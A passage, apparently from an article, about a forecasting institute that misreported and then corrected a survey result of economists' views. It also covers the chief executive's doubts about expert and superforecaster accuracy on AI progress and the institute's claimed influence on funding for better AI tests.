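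This comparison works well for one part of the institute's job. A survey can record economists' views accurately even if the economists are wrong, and outsiders can check whether the institute reported the answers correctly. By this standard, misreporting a panel result was a serious fault and correcting it was the right response. But users of a forecast usually want to know whether it is true. The chief executive says he has been "underwhelmed" by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress, and the institute is trying to identify forecasters who do better.

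The chief executive also claims practical influence. The tournament's forecasters expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's impact had little to do with those tests. He says this partly inspired Open Philanthropy to offer grants for better tests. Other examples, including advice to AI companies and American security officials, are confidential, and the institute has shown the details mainly to its funders. When a critic objected that influencing a decision doesn't prove the influence was good, the chief executive agreed. He said the institute also sets targets for prominent citations of its work.
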